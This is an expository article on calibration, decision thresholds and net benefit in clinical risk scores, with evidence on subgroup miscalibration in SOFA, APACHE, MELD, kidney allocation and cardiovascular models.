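The next table shows the results of applying a 10% threshold to four sets of scores for the 10,000 patients. All four rank the patients identically. The two pairwise models are the ones from earlier.

| Scores | AUC | Patients treated | Cases treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks (0.5%, 4%, 20%) | 0.837 | 500 | 100 | +0.0056 |
| Risks tripled (1.5%, 12%, 60%) | 0.837 | 2,000 | 160 | −0.0044 |
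| Pairwise logistic, uncorrected (20%, 67%, 92%) | 0.837 | 10,000 | 200 | −0.0889 |
| Pairwise exponential, total corrected (1.3%, 3.6%, 8.4%) | 0.837 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the true risks, the clinic treats 100 cases and 400 non-cases. Each non-case treated subtracts one-ninth of a case, so the result is 100 − 44 = 56 per 10,000 patients. With the uncorrected pairwise scores, the clinic treats everyone and the result is 200 − 1,089 = −889. It would do better to ignore the model and treat nobody, which gives a result of 0. A score of 10% from this model corresponds to a true risk of 0.23%, so the clinic is in effect accepting 441 unnecessary treatments for each case treated instead of the nine it intended.

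The exponential model fails in the opposite direction, because nobody reaches 10%.

A clinic could keep the uncorrected logistic scores and raise the cut-off to 84%, the score that corresponds to a true risk of 10%. That works, but finding that cut-off requires the same outcome data as recalibrating the model.

Some developers choose the cut-off from the ROC curve instead, at the point where sensitivity minus the false positive rate, the *Youden index*, is largest. The curve has a slope of 1 at that point. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that net benefit is highest where the slope is (1 − π)/π × t/(1 − t), which is 5.4 in the example cohort. The cohort's curve has three segments, with slopes of 12.25, 2.04 and 0.25, so the Youden cut-off treats the high and middle groups, and the net benefit is −0.0044. The two cut-offs agree only when the threshold equals the base rate. In Rousson and Zumbrunn's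 example, 1,403 of 4,658 people in a heart study died of coronary disease within 30 years, a base rate of 30%, and the Youden cut-off was 30.6%. As the doctor's threshold moved away from 30.6%, net benefit at the Youden cut-off soon fell below that of treating everyone or no one.

### Calibration at the threshold

A threshold rule can select the right patients even when some predictions are wrong. A model that gave the three groups 5%, 8% and 50% would predict almost four times too many cases, yet using it at a 10% threshold would select the same 500 patients for treatment as using the true risks. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) prove a general version in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*. If a score rises with the true event rate, then among the recalibrated versions that keep its order, a version has the highest possible net benefit at a threshold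 if and only if it is calibrated at that threshold.

Platt scaling fits its slope and intercept to all patients equally, so it may fit the crowd of low-risk patients well and still be off at the threshold. Mishra and colleagues propose two alternatives:

- *Weighted recalibration* counts patients more heavily when the observed event rate at their score is close to the threshold.
- *Constrained recalibration* first estimates the highest net benefit that any recalibration could reach. It then takes the best-fitting slope and intercept among those that come within one standard error of it.

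Standardised net benefit is net benefit divided by the base rate, so a perfect model scores 1. In one simulation with a 30% threshold, the original model's risks were too low near the threshold and too high elsewhere. With 5,000 patients to recalibrate on, Platt scaling raised the standardised net benefit from 0.430 to 0.455, and the two new methods, weighting and a constrained method, raised it to about 0.50. Both new methods focus on a small part of the risk range, which leaves less data to fit. With 500 patients, weighting did no better than Platt scaling (both 0.446), and the constrained method reached 0.458.

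Mishra and colleagues then recalibrated the standard American calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk, using a cohort study with participants from several ethnic groups. Guidelines set a statin threshold of 7.5% for this risk. Platt scaling came close to the best achievable net benefit across all 4,830 eligible participants, but not among the 538 Black men. Their mean predicted risk was 12.5%, but only 7.1% had an event.

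| Recalibration | Cases above 7.5% | Non-cases above 7.5% | Standardised net benefit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 65% | 0.175 | −0.08 to 0.43 |
| Platt scaling | 55% | 35% | 0.165 | −0.08 to 0.41 |
| Constrained | 58% | 36% | 0.211 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Weighted | 76% | 43% | 0.295 | 0.01 to 0.58 |

Platt scaling removes the average overestimate, but it moves so many cases below the threshold that net benefit doesn't improve. However, the intervals overlap almost entirely and come from about 38 events, so the order of the four rows could easily be due to chance.

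Calibrating a model near the decision threshold at the expense of accuracy elsewhere is risky if people use the predicted risk in other ways. A patient who asks how likely a heart attack is, or who would take a statin only if their risk were above 15%, needs the predictions to be accurate at other risk levels too.

### One threshold for every group

If treatment has the same harm and benefit in each group, the best threshold is also the same, provided the model is calibrated in each group. In the earlier example of groups A and B, pooled recalibration gave B's middle-pattern patients a predicted risk of 7.8% when their true risk was 11.5%. At a 10% threshold, 1,561 patients in B who should expect to benefit therefore go untreated, including 180 of the group's 600 cases.

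Many fairness methods aim for something other than calibration within groups. One common target is *equalised odds*, which requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, tested whether training for such targets gives any group of patients better decisions. They used insurance claims for 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and weren't taking statins. The outcome was a heart attack, stroke or fatal coronary disease within ten years. After correction for incomplete follow-up, its incidence ranged from 8.3% in Asian patients to 13.6% in Black patients, and was 25.3% in patients with chronic kidney disease.

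To compute net benefit they assumed that a statin lowers risk by the same proportion for everyone. They put this at 27.5%, from trial evidence on how far statins lower cholesterol and how far that lowers risk. Their formula then simplifies to

net benefit = share treated × 0.275 × (event rate among the treated − t).

If a model flags 40% of patients, 20% of those would have an event without treatment, and treatment cuts that risk by 27.5%, then the net benefit at a threshold of 7.5% is 0.4 × 0.275 × (0.20 − 0.075) ≈ 0.014. That is about 14 events avoided per 1,000 people after subtracting the harms of treatment.

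In their first experiment, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues compared a single model trained on all patients with log loss, the baseline, with five alternatives: a separate model for each group, a penalty on differences between groups in log loss or in AUC, and the robust optimisation described earlier, based on either log loss or AUC. They evaluated all the models at thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, and no alternative consistently beat the baseline. Separate models and AUC-based robust optimisation did slightly better for some groups. But no alternative beat the baseline for any group on *calibrated net benefit*, which the researchers calculated after moving each model's cut-off to the score where the observed risk equalled the threshold. So the small gains had come from better calibration at the threshold, not from better ranking.

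In this experiment, AUC-based objectives often improved calibration for some groups, whereas choosing models by AUC worsened overall calibration in the earlier hospital study. The baseline modestly overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, which left room for improvement. The AUC-based methods still trained on log loss, so this experiment doesn't test a pairwise loss either.

The second experiment added a penalty for violating equalised odds, at five strengths. The two weakest penalties slightly improved calibration. The strongest ones equalised the error rates by pushing everyone's prediction towards the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Net benefit fell clearly in every group, mostly because of miscalibration and less because of the lower AUC. Adjusting the cut-offs recovered most of the loss, but the error rates then differed between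 groups again, as one should expect from well-calibrated models when incidence differs.

The study is less decisive than its size suggests, for two reasons. First, about 82% of the patients had no known ten-year outcome because they left the insurer, died, started a statin or ran out of follow-up, so the estimates depend on weighting the remaining patients to represent them. Second, the average risk in each racial and ethnic group was above 7.5%, so even treating everybody has a positive net benefit at that threshold, and a model can add less.

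### The case for ranking alone

The best argument for training on AUC is that many clinics don't use a threshold. Suppose a clinic has places for 5% of the example cohort. The true risks and the uncorrected pairwise scores both rank the 500 high-risk patients first, so the clinic would select the same people, including the same 100 cases, with either. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) describes allocation as a problem for which an accurate ranking of individuals is enough. Such a clinic would waste effort by collecting outcomes to recalibrate the scores.

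I think this argument is correct, but it supports ranking in general, not the AUC in particular. Only the order near the cut-off affects who gets a place, while the AUC counts pairs from the whole list. The next table shows the two coarse models from earlier, with ties broken at random.

| Model | AUC | Cases among 500 treated | Cases among 2,000 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.837 | 100 | 160 |
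| 20% and 1.05% | 0.730 | 100 | 116 |
| 8% and 0.5% | 0.806 | 40 | 160 |

With 500 places, the model with the lower AUC finds two and a half times as many cases as the other model, but with 2,000 places it finds fewer. A developer who knows how many places are available should compare models at that number.

The clinic also can't decide from a ranking whether to fill its places. If it has 2,000 places and treatment is worthwhile only above 10% risk, filling them all means treating 1,500 people whose risk is 4%, and the net benefit drops from +0.0056 to −0.0044. The clinic should leave those 1,500 places empty or give them to someone else.

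Deciding how many places to pay for also requires calibrated risks. Raising the capacity from 500 to 1,000 would bring in 500 middle-risk patients, 20 of whom are cases. Reading the uncorrected pairwise scores as probabilities gives an estimate of 335 cases. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the value of more screening capacity with that of a better model, and concludes that prediction isn't always the most important part of the problem. A planner can't make that comparison for a particular clinic without knowing how many cases each extra place would reach.

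Real capacity limits are often flexible. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate the net benefit a model can still achieve when, for example, only three intensive-care beds are free. They then allow the hospital to convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients, which recovers some of the lost benefit but makes each false positive more harmful. A strict limit of three beds requires only a ranking of patients, but deciding whether to convert a bed requires comparing a patient's risk with a higher threshold, so the predicted risks at the top of the list have to be right.

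### A common scale across groups and sites

A capacity rule also assumes that patients with equal scores have equal risks, whichever group or hospital they come from. Calibration in every group guarantees this, but the rule only needs the relationship between score and observed risk to be the same in every group, a condition Pfohl, Xu and colleagues call *sufficiency*. Training only on pairs within each group doesn't ensure sufficiency, because it can leave each group's scores shifted by a different constant.

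Suppose groups A and B, with 10,000 patients each, are on one list for 1,000 places. If patients are ranked by true risk, the 684 high-pattern patients in B come first, at 43.9% risk. The remaining places go to 316 of the 500 high-pattern patients in A, who have a 20% risk.

| Scores | Places for A | Places for B | Cases among the treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 316 | 684 | 363 |
| Within-group pairs, equal constants | 422 | 578 | 338 |
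| Within-group pairs, A's constant higher by 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 120 |

In the second row, high-pattern patients in both groups have the same score, so places are assigned among them by lot. About 106 patients in B with a 43.9% risk lose their place to patients in A with a 20% risk. In the third row, A's scores happened to end training two log-odds units higher than B's. Group A gets every place, including 500 for patients with a 4% risk, and group B gets none although it has 600 of the 800 cases. The AUC within each group is 0.837 in all three rows, so a developer who checks each group's AUC separately would see no difference.

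The gap of 2 is invented, and a developer who looked at the list would probably notice that group B was missing. Smaller gaps are harder to spot, and could arise when several hospitals refer patients to one specialist service and each scores them with its own locally trained model. The remedy is to recalibrate at each site, or at least to estimate the shift between sites, and both require outcomes from every site.

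Even perfect calibration doesn't settle who should get the places. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues point out that when a service can take only a fixed number of people, some patients above the best threshold go without, and these patients may be unevenly spread across groups if risk is unevenly spread too. In the first row of the table, the 184 high-pattern patients who miss out are all in A. They miss out because the service is too small, not because the model is wrong, and the researchers suggest that patients and other affected people should help decide how to share the places.

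### When high risk doesn't mean high benefit

The threshold derivation assumed that B is the same for every case. If B varies, selecting patients by risk can pick the wrong ones, even when the risks are exactly right. Suppose a treatment prevents 80% of events in the example cohort's middle group but only 10% in the high group, perhaps because the disease there is too advanced. Treatment then lowers average risk by 3.2 percentage points in the middle group and by 2.0 in the high group. A clinic with 500 places would prevent 10 events by treating the high group and 16 by treating 500 people from the middle group.

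*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) states the difference formally. Write Y(0) for a person's outcome without treatment and Y(1) for the outcome with it. Risk-based targeting selects people by the expected value of Y(0) given their features, and the best policy selects them by the expected difference between Y(1) and Y(0) given those features. Most deployed models instead predict the outcome under whatever care people received in the past, so their predictions can go wrong when that care changes. This also affects the threshold rule, because p in the derivation is the risk without treatment.

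In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) used data from five randomised trials to study how much risk-based targeting loses in practice. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, a job training programme, liquorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and small school classes in Tennessee. In most of them, people with worse expected outcomes seemed to gain more from treatment, but the estimates were very uncertain, and for job training the relationship was flat.

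They then compared allocating a limited number of treatments by predicted risk, by predicted effect and at random. Targeting by risk tended to do better than random allocation, though the confidence intervals overlapped in all five trials. Targeting by predicted effect was significantly better than targeting by risk only in the school trial. The trials had too little data, or the wrong features, to predict who would benefit.

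Sharma and Wilder also simulated a much better effect model by giving it part of each person's actual outcome. It beat risk-based targeting in all five trials, and in most cases still did after they deliberately biased the data. A policymaker would usually have had to give someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th to prefer the risk rule. No real model has outcome data in advance, so this result shows how much better data might help, but a clinic can't count on that gain.

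However, *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) finds that extremely coarse estimates of treatment effects can still give near-optimal allocations. An error matters only if it moves someone across the cut-off, which is similar to the reason ranking is enough for a capacity rule.

Institutions may also have reasons to allocate by risk even when the effects are known. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that giving priority to the people who are worst off fits common ideas of need, and they ask institutions that choose this to say so openly. A hospital might reasonably treat the sickest patients first even if others would benefit somewhat more.

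Calibrated risks are still useful for a benefit rule when trials show that a treatment cuts risk by about the same proportion in everyone, as Pfohl, Xu and colleagues assumed for statins. The expected gain is then that proportion times the patient's risk. With a 27.5% reduction, risks in the example cohort's three groups would fall by 0.14, 1.1 and 5.5 percentage points. Ranking by risk or by benefit gives the same list in that case, but a doctor who wants to tell a patient whether the gain is worth the side effects needs to know its size, which the patient's rank doesn't provide.

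## Clinical scores used to allocate care: evidence on subgroup calibration

Hospitals use scores to decide who gets an intensive care bed, a donor liver or a statin. Experts agreed on the points for SOFA, a score of organ failure, and most of the other best-known scores come from regression. Their developers did not train them to maximise AUC, so a ranking loss can't explain their errors. But researchers have often judged these scores by AUC, and studies that also compared scores with outcomes in each group found errors that AUC did not reveal.

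An error in a score affects patients differently depending on the allocation rule, because some rules put the patients with the highest scores first and others put them last.

| Score | What it allocates | Who comes first | Effect of a score that is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA, in a crisis | Intensive care | Lowest scores | Lower priority |
| Pneumonia scores | Hospital and intensive care admission | Patients above a cut-off | Earlier admission |
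| MELD | Donor livers | Highest scores | Higher priority |
| Predicted survival of a kidney graft | Donor kidneys, in simulations | Longest predicted survival | Higher priority |
| Cardiovascular risk | Preventive drugs | Patients above a threshold | Treatment more often |

### Intensive care scores

Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, tested three severity scores on 166,751 US intensive care admissions. APACHE IVa estimates the risk of death in hospital from 142 variables, including age, chronic illness, diagnosis and the worst measurements from the first 24 hours. Its developers used data from 104 intensive care units. OASIS needs only ten variables, and its developers used data from 81,087 admissions to 86 units. Hospitals use such scores mostly to adjust for how ill their patients were when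 comparing death rates.

The table shows the AUC and the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) for each group. The APACHE results come from 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, and the OASIS results from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

| Patients | APACHE IVa, AUC | APACHE IVa, O:E | OASIS, AUC | OASIS, O:E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Black | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
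| Hispanic | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| White | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The ratios show that both scores overestimate deaths most for Black and Hispanic patients, while the AUCs show no consistent pattern across the two scores. With APACHE, these two groups also have the highest AUCs, so anyone who compared only AUCs would conclude that the score worked best for them.

Both scores also predicted too many deaths overall (14,097 predicted against 10,562 observed for APACHE, and 6,113 against 4,847 for OASIS). Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the models may be out of date, but this would not explain why the error differs between groups. Scaling down every APACHE prediction by 25% would correct the total but still leave predicted deaths among Black patients 12% too high. The same kind of correction to OASIS would leave predicted deaths 24% too high for Hispanic patients and 17% too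 low for Asian patients.

The study can't identify the cause. Sarkar and colleagues think it unlikely that Black and Hispanic patients received better care. They suggest that the scores compare every patient with the same normal baseline, so a patient whose blood results have been abnormal for years looks acutely ill. Whatever the cause, comparing an intensive care unit's death rate with the predicted rate would make a unit with many Black patients seem to save more lives than it does.

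### Crisis triage with SOFA

SOFA gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, for a total of 0 to 24. It was designed to describe how ill patients with sepsis are, and it doesn't estimate a probability. Many US states nevertheless rely heavily on it in their *crisis standards of care*, the rules for rationing intensive care when there are too few beds or ventilators. These rules give priority to the patients most likely to survive, which in practice means those with low SOFA scores. The top priority tier covers scores below 6 in a Pennsylvania rule, below 8 in a New York rule and below 9 in a Maryland rule.

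Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, applied these rules to 111,885 admissions of Black and White patients. They used the same database that Sarkar and colleagues used to test APACHE, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. The median score was 4 in both groups, and the Pennsylvania rule put 66.9% of Black and 68.0% of White patients in the top tier. Miller and colleagues point out that an earlier study found no disparity because it compared only the share of each group in a tier, not survival within each tier.

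Because the three rules cut the scale at different points, subtracting one rule's tiers from another's gives death rates for six bands of scores.

| SOFA score | White admissions | Black admissions | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 64,774 | 11,163 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–7 | 14,205 | 2,601 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 4,664 | 850 | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| 9–11 | 7,820 | 1,405 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
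| 12–14 | 2,784 | 499 | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| 15 or more | 950 | 170 | 68.6% | 60.6% |

At scores below 9, which cover 88% of Black patients, Black patients died less often than White patients with the same score. The difference disappeared or reversed at scores between 9 and 14. If Black patients had died at the White rate in each score band, 1,519 of them would have died, but 1,365 did, or 10% fewer.

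Miller and colleagues estimated how many Black patients the rules would wrongly push down the list. They had to raise the cut-off for Black patients by two points before eligible patients of both races had the same average death rate, after adjusting for hospital. By this estimate, in a shortage so severe that only the top tier gets a bed, the Pennsylvania rule would have wrongly excluded 2,601 admissions, or 15.6% of all Black patients' admissions.

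The score does overestimate Black patients' risk, but 2,601 is probably too high a count of those it puts on the wrong side of the cut-off. The 2,601 are the Black patients with scores of 6 or 7, and 9.4% of them died. White patients with those scores, whom the rule would still exclude, had a death rate of 11.1%, while the average for White patients in the top tier was 3.8%. Equal averages don't mean that patients at the cut-off have equal risks. A shift of less than one point would be enough to match risks at scores of 6 and 7, at least before any adjustment for hospital.

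*Equitably allocating resources during crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) found errors in the same direction in a different dataset of 113,158 patients (24% Black) with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA had an AUC of 0.68. LAPS2, which relies more on laboratory results, had an AUC of 0.76 and was better calibrated, but both scores overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. The study estimated that crisis rules would wrongly deny top priority to 9.4% of all Black patients.

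Some of the error comes from creatinine, a waste product that SOFA uses to measure kidney function. Black patients have higher average creatinine than White patients with the same kidney function. Ashana and colleagues reduced the miscalibration by leaving creatinine out of SOFA. Miller and colleagues also found that Black patients had lower mortality than White patients with the same kidney points, but higher mortality than White patients with the same platelet points.

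Age is a larger source of error. Many states removed age from their rules, following guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) fitted models with and without age to patients on life support at hospitals in and around Chicago, most of them with COVID-19. It then tested the models at ten hospitals in the St. Louis area, after recalibrating them to the overall death rate there. SOFA alone had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance, and adding age raised it to 0.62.

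| St. Louis patients | Predicted deaths, SOFA alone | Predicted deaths, SOFA and age | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 13.7% | 14.2% | 14.5% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 13.6% | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| Hispanic | 13.2% | 11.9% | 8.9% |

SOFA alone predicted 13% mortality for patients under 40, of whom 5% died, and 14% for patients over 80, of whom 31% died. A rule that used SOFA to ration care in a crisis would therefore turn away young patients who were likely to live in favour of old patients with slightly lower scores. Adding age corrected most of this error but only a small part of the overestimate of mortality for Black patients in St. Louis. The figures for Hispanic patients come from only 58 people.

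The level of risk was also wrong for COVID-19 patients. Many crisis rules treated a SOFA score of 6 or more as a sign of poor survival, but *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* reports that only 33% of COVID-19 patients with such scores died. The harm in all these studies is projected, because researchers applied the rules to past patients who had received care. None of the hospitals in Hermsen and colleagues' study activated its crisis rules.

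### Pneumonia scores

Doctors use pneumonia scores to decide whether a patient can go home, needs a hospital bed or needs intensive care. One of the simplest, CURB-65, gives a point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (Bradley, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) compared seven scores in 6,479 White and 1,780 Black patients at eight hospitals in Louisville, Kentucky.

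For six of the seven scores, the AUCs for death in hospital differed by less than 0.03 between Black and White patients. The seventh, a set of criteria from two American medical societies, had a higher AUC for Black patients (0.873 against 0.809). Bradley and colleagues conclude that most of the scores perform equally well in both groups, but they base this on the AUCs and give no calibration statistic. They do report that death rates were similar in both groups within each risk class, except in the most severe classes, where White patients died more often.

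That exception is in the same direction as the SOFA results, but the consequence would differ. If a pneumonia score overstates a Black patient's risk, the patient gets hospital care sooner. That care may be unnecessary, but it doesn't deny anyone a bed unless beds are short.

The study also shows why the share of each group classed as severe doesn't measure a score's calibration. CURB-65 classed 37.5% of White patients and 25.1% of Black patients as severe. Black patients had a lower death rate (5.6% against 7.5%) and a lower median age (61 against 69), so even a well-calibrated score should class a smaller share of them as severe. Whether 25.1% is the right share depends on the death rate at each score in each group.

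### Livers, MELD and sex

In liver allocation, the sickest patients come first. MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, began as a regression model of survival after an operation that relieves pressure in the veins around the liver. The United States has used it to rank patients on the waiting list since 2002. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, give the formula:

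MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 6.43,

where INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Scores run from 6 to 40.

Creatinine also causes an error here for women, who have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine than men with equally poor kidney function. All else equal, a woman with a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL scores 2.3 points lower than a man with 1.4 mg/dL. According to *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026), this effect makes women's scores up to 2.4 points too low in MELD-Na, a later version that includes sodium. The original MELD score is ten times a log hazard plus a constant, so 2.4 points on it correspond to a 27% higher death rate.

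Underestimating a woman's risk moves her down the transplant list, and she may die waiting. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites studies in which waitlisted women had 30% higher odds of death than men. Women were 9% less likely than men to get a transplant before MELD and 14% less likely afterwards. Errors in the score probably explain only part of this, because small women also have trouble finding a liver that fits, and fewer women have the liver cancers that earn extra points. Policy can increase the effect of an error. *Sex Differences in Excess Mortality* suggests that rules introduced in 2012, which gave patients with scores above 15 or 35 access to livers from a wider area, may have directed livers from women to men with higher scores.

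Kim and colleagues published a revision, MELD 3.0, in 2021, and the United States adopted it in 2023. It adds 1.33 points for women, includes the blood protein albumin and caps creatinine at 3.0 mg/dL. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* reports that the concordance statistic for death within 90 days rose from 0.862 to 0.869. This small gain is a poor measure of how much the ranking changed. The new score correctly moved 15% of women and 4% of men to a different risk category. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of the waiting list, deaths fell from 7,850 to 7,788.

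Dale and colleagues reviewed 127 articles on American organ allocation, published up to September 2023, and found no analysis that compared MELD 3.0's predictions for women with its predictions for men. They therefore question whether the older scores had a predictive error to correct, and whether the 1.33 points that MELD 3.0 adds for women are the right amount. They also argue that a score should only predict, and that the allocation rule should address fairness separately, because one number can't do both well.

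*GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* (Rodríguez-Perálvarez, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2024) later tested the first point in 6,071 patients on Spain's national waiting list. If a score fully captures a patient's risk, adding sex to a regression that already contains the score should not improve the prediction. Sex predicted death or removal for sickness within 90 days when the regression contained MELD or MELD-Na, but not when it contained MELD 3.0 or GEMA-Na. GEMA-Na replaces creatinine with an estimate of kidney function that takes sex into account.

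The older scores underestimated women's risk, and the revision removed at least a large part of the error. Only 74 women in the study died or became too sick for a transplant, so a moderate difference between the sexes could remain without reaching statistical significance.

Di Napoli and colleagues compared American patients listed in the 443 days before the switch to MELD 3.0 with those listed in the 443 days after. They conclude that the new score failed to close the gap, but their data don't clearly support this.

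| Period | Women surviving 180 days on the list | Men surviving 180 days on the list | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before MELD 3.0 | 92.94% | 93.89% | 0.95 |
| After MELD 3.0 | 92.26% | 92.77% | 0.51 |

The gap nearly halved, mainly because men's survival fell by more than women's. The confidence intervals for women and men overlap in both periods, so these data can't show whether the change was real. Survival on the list also depends on who receives the livers, so it doesn't directly test whether the score predicts women's risk correctly.

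### Kidneys

The US kidney allocation system combines waiting time with predictions of how long a kidney will function and how long its recipient will live. In *The effectiveness, equity and explainability of health service resource allocation*, van de Klundert, de Vries and colleagues (2025) studied what could happen if such predictions alone decided who received each kidney. They fitted three models of graft survival to US transplants from 2011 to 2013 and used the predictions in a simulated waiting list. The table shows results for the Cox model, a standard survival regression. The first rule gave each kidney to the compatible patient with the longest predicted graft survival, and the second gave it to the compatible patient who had waited longest.

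| Patients | C-index | Predicted five-year graft survival, percentage points | Transplanted, longest survival first | Transplanted, longest wait first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.629 | 5.7 too low | 56% | 59% |
| Black | 0.585 | 6.8 too high | 69% | 59% |
| Hispanic | 0.647 | 1.7 too low | 62% | 63% |
| White | 0.616 | 4.0 too high | 63% | 62% |

Here the model overestimates a good outcome, which helps the group whose prediction is too high. Black patients gained transplants and Asian patients lost them. Comparing C-indexes would not have predicted this, because the C-index was lowest for the group that gained. The C-index was also lower for women than for men (0.582 against 0.627), although the model's average error was smaller for women (1.3 percentage points against 4.7).

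A group's average error doesn't always predict whether it gains from the allocation. A random survival forest overestimated graft survival by 7.3 points for Black patients and 3.4 for White patients, similar to the Cox model's errors. Yet when kidneys were allocated using the forest's predictions, 70% of White patients and 59% of Black patients received one. Each kidney goes to the patient with the highest prediction on the list, so errors among the few patients at the top matter more than the group's average. These results come from a simulation that ignored tissue matching, and the US system gives weight to waiting time, which would dampen such effects.

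Dale and colleagues give another example of a large change in predicted risk that barely affects ranking. The original American index of donor kidney quality multiplied the predicted rate of graft failure by 1.196 if the donor was Black. Removing this factor changed the C-statistic from 0.640 to 0.639. Hospitals discard more kidneys with poor scores, so the factor affected whether kidneys from Black donors were used, but the C-statistic barely helps in judging whether the factor was correct.

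### Preventing heart disease

American guidelines recommend the Pooled Cohort Equations for deciding who should consider a statin. These four equations, fitted separately for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, predict a heart attack or stroke within ten years. CHARGE-AF, another regression score, predicts atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes) within five years and could help doctors choose whom to screen. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues, 2022) tested both on records from two American health-data collections and the UK Biobank, a large British study. The table shows results by age from the largest dataset, which had more than 3.6 million people for each score.

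| Score and group | Age | C-index | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARGE-AF, everyone | 45–54 | 0.721 | 1.22 |
| CHARGE-AF, everyone | 85–90 | 0.566 | 0.42 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations, White women | 40–49 | 0.655 | 0.58 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations, White women | 70–79 | 0.580 | 0.47 |

Some of the fall in the C-index is unavoidable. Age is a strong predictor of both diseases, so a score discriminates less well among people of similar age. The low slopes are a separate problem. With a slope of 0.47, if the equations predict that one woman in her seventies has twice the event rate of another, the real ratio is about 1.4.

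The calibration slope measures only the spread of predicted risks, so when it is below 0.7, the average predicted risk could still be too high, too low or correct. Kartoun and colleagues interpret such a slope as a tendency to overestimate risk, but it can't detect an overall overestimate like the one Mishra and colleagues found for Black men.

The study also compares sensitivity, the share of cases that a score flags, at the usual thresholds. Among people aged 50 to 59, the Pooled Cohort Equations had a sensitivity 38 percentage points lower for women than for men, and 24 points higher for Black than for White people. CHARGE-AF's sensitivity was instead 17 points lower for Black than for White people aged 75 to 84, because it adds risk for being White. These gaps don't show which predictions are wrong, since a calibrated score also produces them when one group has more disease than another,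 though Kartoun and colleagues treat them as signs of possible unfairness.

The American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations in 2023. The main additions are kidney function as a predictor, heart failure as an outcome, and 30-year as well as 10-year risk estimates (Harris, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*). PREVENT has separate equations for women and men but leaves out race. This removes the risk that a separate equation for Black men is miscalibrated, but one equation now has to fit men of every race, and only a check within each group can show whether it does. Harris and colleagues also note that the data behind PREVENT included few people with substance use disorders.

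### A score calibrated for the wrong outcome

Calibration in each group isn't enough if the recorded outcome poorly measures what the clinic cares about. American health systems use commercial scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such score, which predicted how much a patient's care would cost, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

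Black and White patients with the same score had about the same later costs, so the score was calibrated for cost in both groups. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions. The health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated their need. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

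Recalibration, including multicalibration, would not help here because it would fit the predictions to cost, and the predictions already match cost. The developer has to choose a different outcome to predict, such as the number of chronic conditions that flare up.

### A model with the right totals in every group

Some models have good subgroup calibration. Harris and colleagues used logistic regression to predict heart disease, stroke or heart failure within three years among 6,940 adults with recorded cocaine or methamphetamine use, 59% of them Black. The ratio of observed to expected events was 1.00 for Black patients, White patients, women and men. The AUC varied more, from 0.689 for White patients to 0.734 for men.

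The ratios are less impressive than they look, because Harris and colleagues calculated them on the same patients they used to fit the model. The model has indicators for sex and for Black race, and the final fit had no penalty, so the predicted totals for women, men and Black patients had to match the observed ones. White patients have no indicator, but they make up 86% of the patients who aren't Black, whose total also had to match.

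The model has an indicator for people who used only cocaine, but none that separates people who used only methamphetamine from those who used both drugs. Among the 261 who used both, 21% more people had an event than the model predicted, although this could be chance in such a small group. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was also larger for Black patients (0.015) than for the other groups (0.008 to 0.012), even though the total number of events predicted for Black patients matched the number observed.

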